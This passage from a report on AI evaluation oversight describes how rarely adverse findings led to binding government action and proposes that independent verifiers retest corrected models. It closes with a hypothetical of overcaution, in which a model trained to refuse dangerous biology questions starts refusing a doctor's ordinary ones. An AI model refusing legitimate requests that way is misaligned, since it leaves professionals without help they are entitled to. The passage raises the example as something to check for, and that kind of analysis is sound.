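Governments rarely forced the companies to act. The researchers found some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action. This makes the companies' own follow-up more important. The accord makes a board committee responsible for ensuring that problems are fixed, but it doesn't require the committee to tell the evaluator or the public what the company did.

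The researchers also compared AI evaluation organisations with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend copying those sectors' formal procedures for responding to a finding, fixing the problem and checking the fix. *Key Institutional Considerations* describes how this could work under an IVO. The company would send the IVO and the supervising body a record of what it had done and why. The IVO would then retest the system in the settings where people use it and check whether the correction had caused related problems. For example, a model trained to refuse dangerous biology questions might start refusing a doctor's ordinary ones.
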